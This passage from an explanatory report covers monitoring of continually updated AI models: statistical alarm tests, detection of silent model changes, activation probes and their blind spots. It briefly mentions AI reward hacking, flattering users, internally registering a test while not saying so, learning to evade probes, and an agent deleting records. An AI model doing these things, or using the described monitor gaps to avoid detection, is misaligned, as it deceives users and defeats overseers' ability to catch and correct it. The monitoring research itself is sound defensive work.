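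The method worked well in most tests. It raised no alarm on ordinary images, or on satellite pictures where errors increased but stayed within the tolerance. With heavily distorted images, it raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method. It also detected a model that had collapsed and was giving every image the same label. But it failed with methods that adapt only a model's last layer, until the researchers used a measure other than uncertainty. They also accepted a 20% chance of a false alarm, and they note that the delays might still be too long where late detection has serious consequences.

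The betting test can also follow a language model through a series of updates, because it doesn't require the weights to stay fixed. Using the model's uncertainty in place of scores is less reliable. In the *DriftGuard* experiments, uncertainty rose sharply on hate speech written to fool classifiers but hardly changed on the 2017 posts, where the classifier also missed more toxic comments. It may also fail to rise when a chatbot learns to flatter users. Operators need labels to check whether uncertainty rises when performance falls, so people still have to score a small sample.

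The average also includes every step since deployment began, so it responds slowly to later faults. If the error rate is 10% for 900 steps and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 300 steps to reach 15%. A brief rise in errors might never raise it that far.

### Detecting silent changes from outside

Companies that build on another company's model can't see its weights and may not be told when it changes. Chauvin and colleagues developed an inexpensive way to detect updates. At the lowest temperature, a model almost always gives its highest-scoring token. They search for very short prompts on which two tokens tie for the highest score, so that the answer varies between attempts. Even a tiny change in the weights tends to break the tie, after which the model gives the same token every time.

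To check for a change, the method sends five such prompts three times each. If the model is unchanged and the two tied answers to each prompt are equally likely, a given prompt produces three identical answers a quarter of the time, but all five do so only about 0.1% of the time. When given an unchanged model and one changed by a single step of fine-tuning, the method rated the changed one as more different from the original 87% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $2 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

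Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. The method needs usable prompts, which they found for only 78% of the 131 services in a larger survey.

Such a test shows that something has changed, not whether the change is harmful. It would raise an alarm at every release of a system like Composer, so it can't replace a monitor for such a system. It is most useful to customers who need to know when their own safety tests are out of date, and to auditors who want to check that a company still runs the version they examined. It can't reveal changes in other users' stored memories, because the auditor's prompts never retrieve those memories.

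*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) compares features of the text itself, such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, across large numbers of generated reviews and news stories. These features are closer to what users notice. The method distinguished several older OpenAI models, but those models probably differ much more than two successive updates of one system.

### Reading the model's internal activity

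A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity while the model processes text. Probes need little extra computation because the model has already done most of it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, Google DeepMind's probes matched or beat a Gemini model used as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probes passed 8% of traffic to that judge, the combination made fewer errors than the judge alone.

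At that price, an operator could check every response. If the probe were perfectly accurate, it would detect a tripling of the violation rate after 5,300 served responses and about 11 extra violations, instead of 530,000 and 1,060. But DeepMind's probes examine only what users send, so they would miss an update that made the model answer the same requests more harmfully. Anthropic's probes also examine the response.

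Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it in real time. Such probes would be valuable in a loop like Cursor's, where a hack can spread through several versions before users' reactions reveal it.

Other tools turn internal activity into readable text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's internal activity represented being in a test but its written output didn't mention it. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanation, the researchers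 confirmed these cases by other methods.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team needs such tools because newer models do more of their reasoning without putting it into words, which makes their written reasoning less useful to a monitor. Anthropic's products already use monitors based on text descriptions of a model's internal activity, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

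Continual learning can make a probe unreliable, because researchers fit it to one version of the model and each update can change what the internal activity means. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Kaplan's readings exposed harmful training that written reasoning had hidden, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's "refusal direction" hardly distinguished a safe model from an unsafe one. Operators should therefore retest each probe on a fixed set of labelled responses from the new version before relying on it. They should also keep the probe's score out of the reward, or training may teach the model to avoid detection rather than the behaviour.

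### Harm that no alarm limits

Ville's inequality limits how often the test raises a false alarm, but the test can still miss a real rise in violations. If the violation rate triples and then returns to normal after 2,000 scored responses, the rise will usually end before the test has enough evidence to raise an alarm. When 1% of responses are scored, that period covers 200,000 responses and includes 400 extra violations.

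A monitor also misses harms that its rules don't mention. One with no rule about flattery would have found nothing wrong with the flattering answers OpenAI's model gave in April 2025, however many it checked. People should therefore read a few hundred random responses without a checklist, though they will only catch faults they recognise.

Some harms don't appear in any single response. A user may become dependent on a chatbot over months of individually harmless conversations, and an agent may cause damage through several steps that each look reasonable. The operator can score whole conversations or follow a group of users over time, but this produces fewer scores than rating each response, and they arrive later.

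In the example, about 11 extra violations get through before the alarm goes off, even if a perfect judge checks every response. That may be tolerable if the violations are rude answers, but not if an agent could delete a hospital's records, because the first violation already does the damage. The operator has to prevent such actions through the agent's permissions, for example by requiring a person's approval for every deletion.
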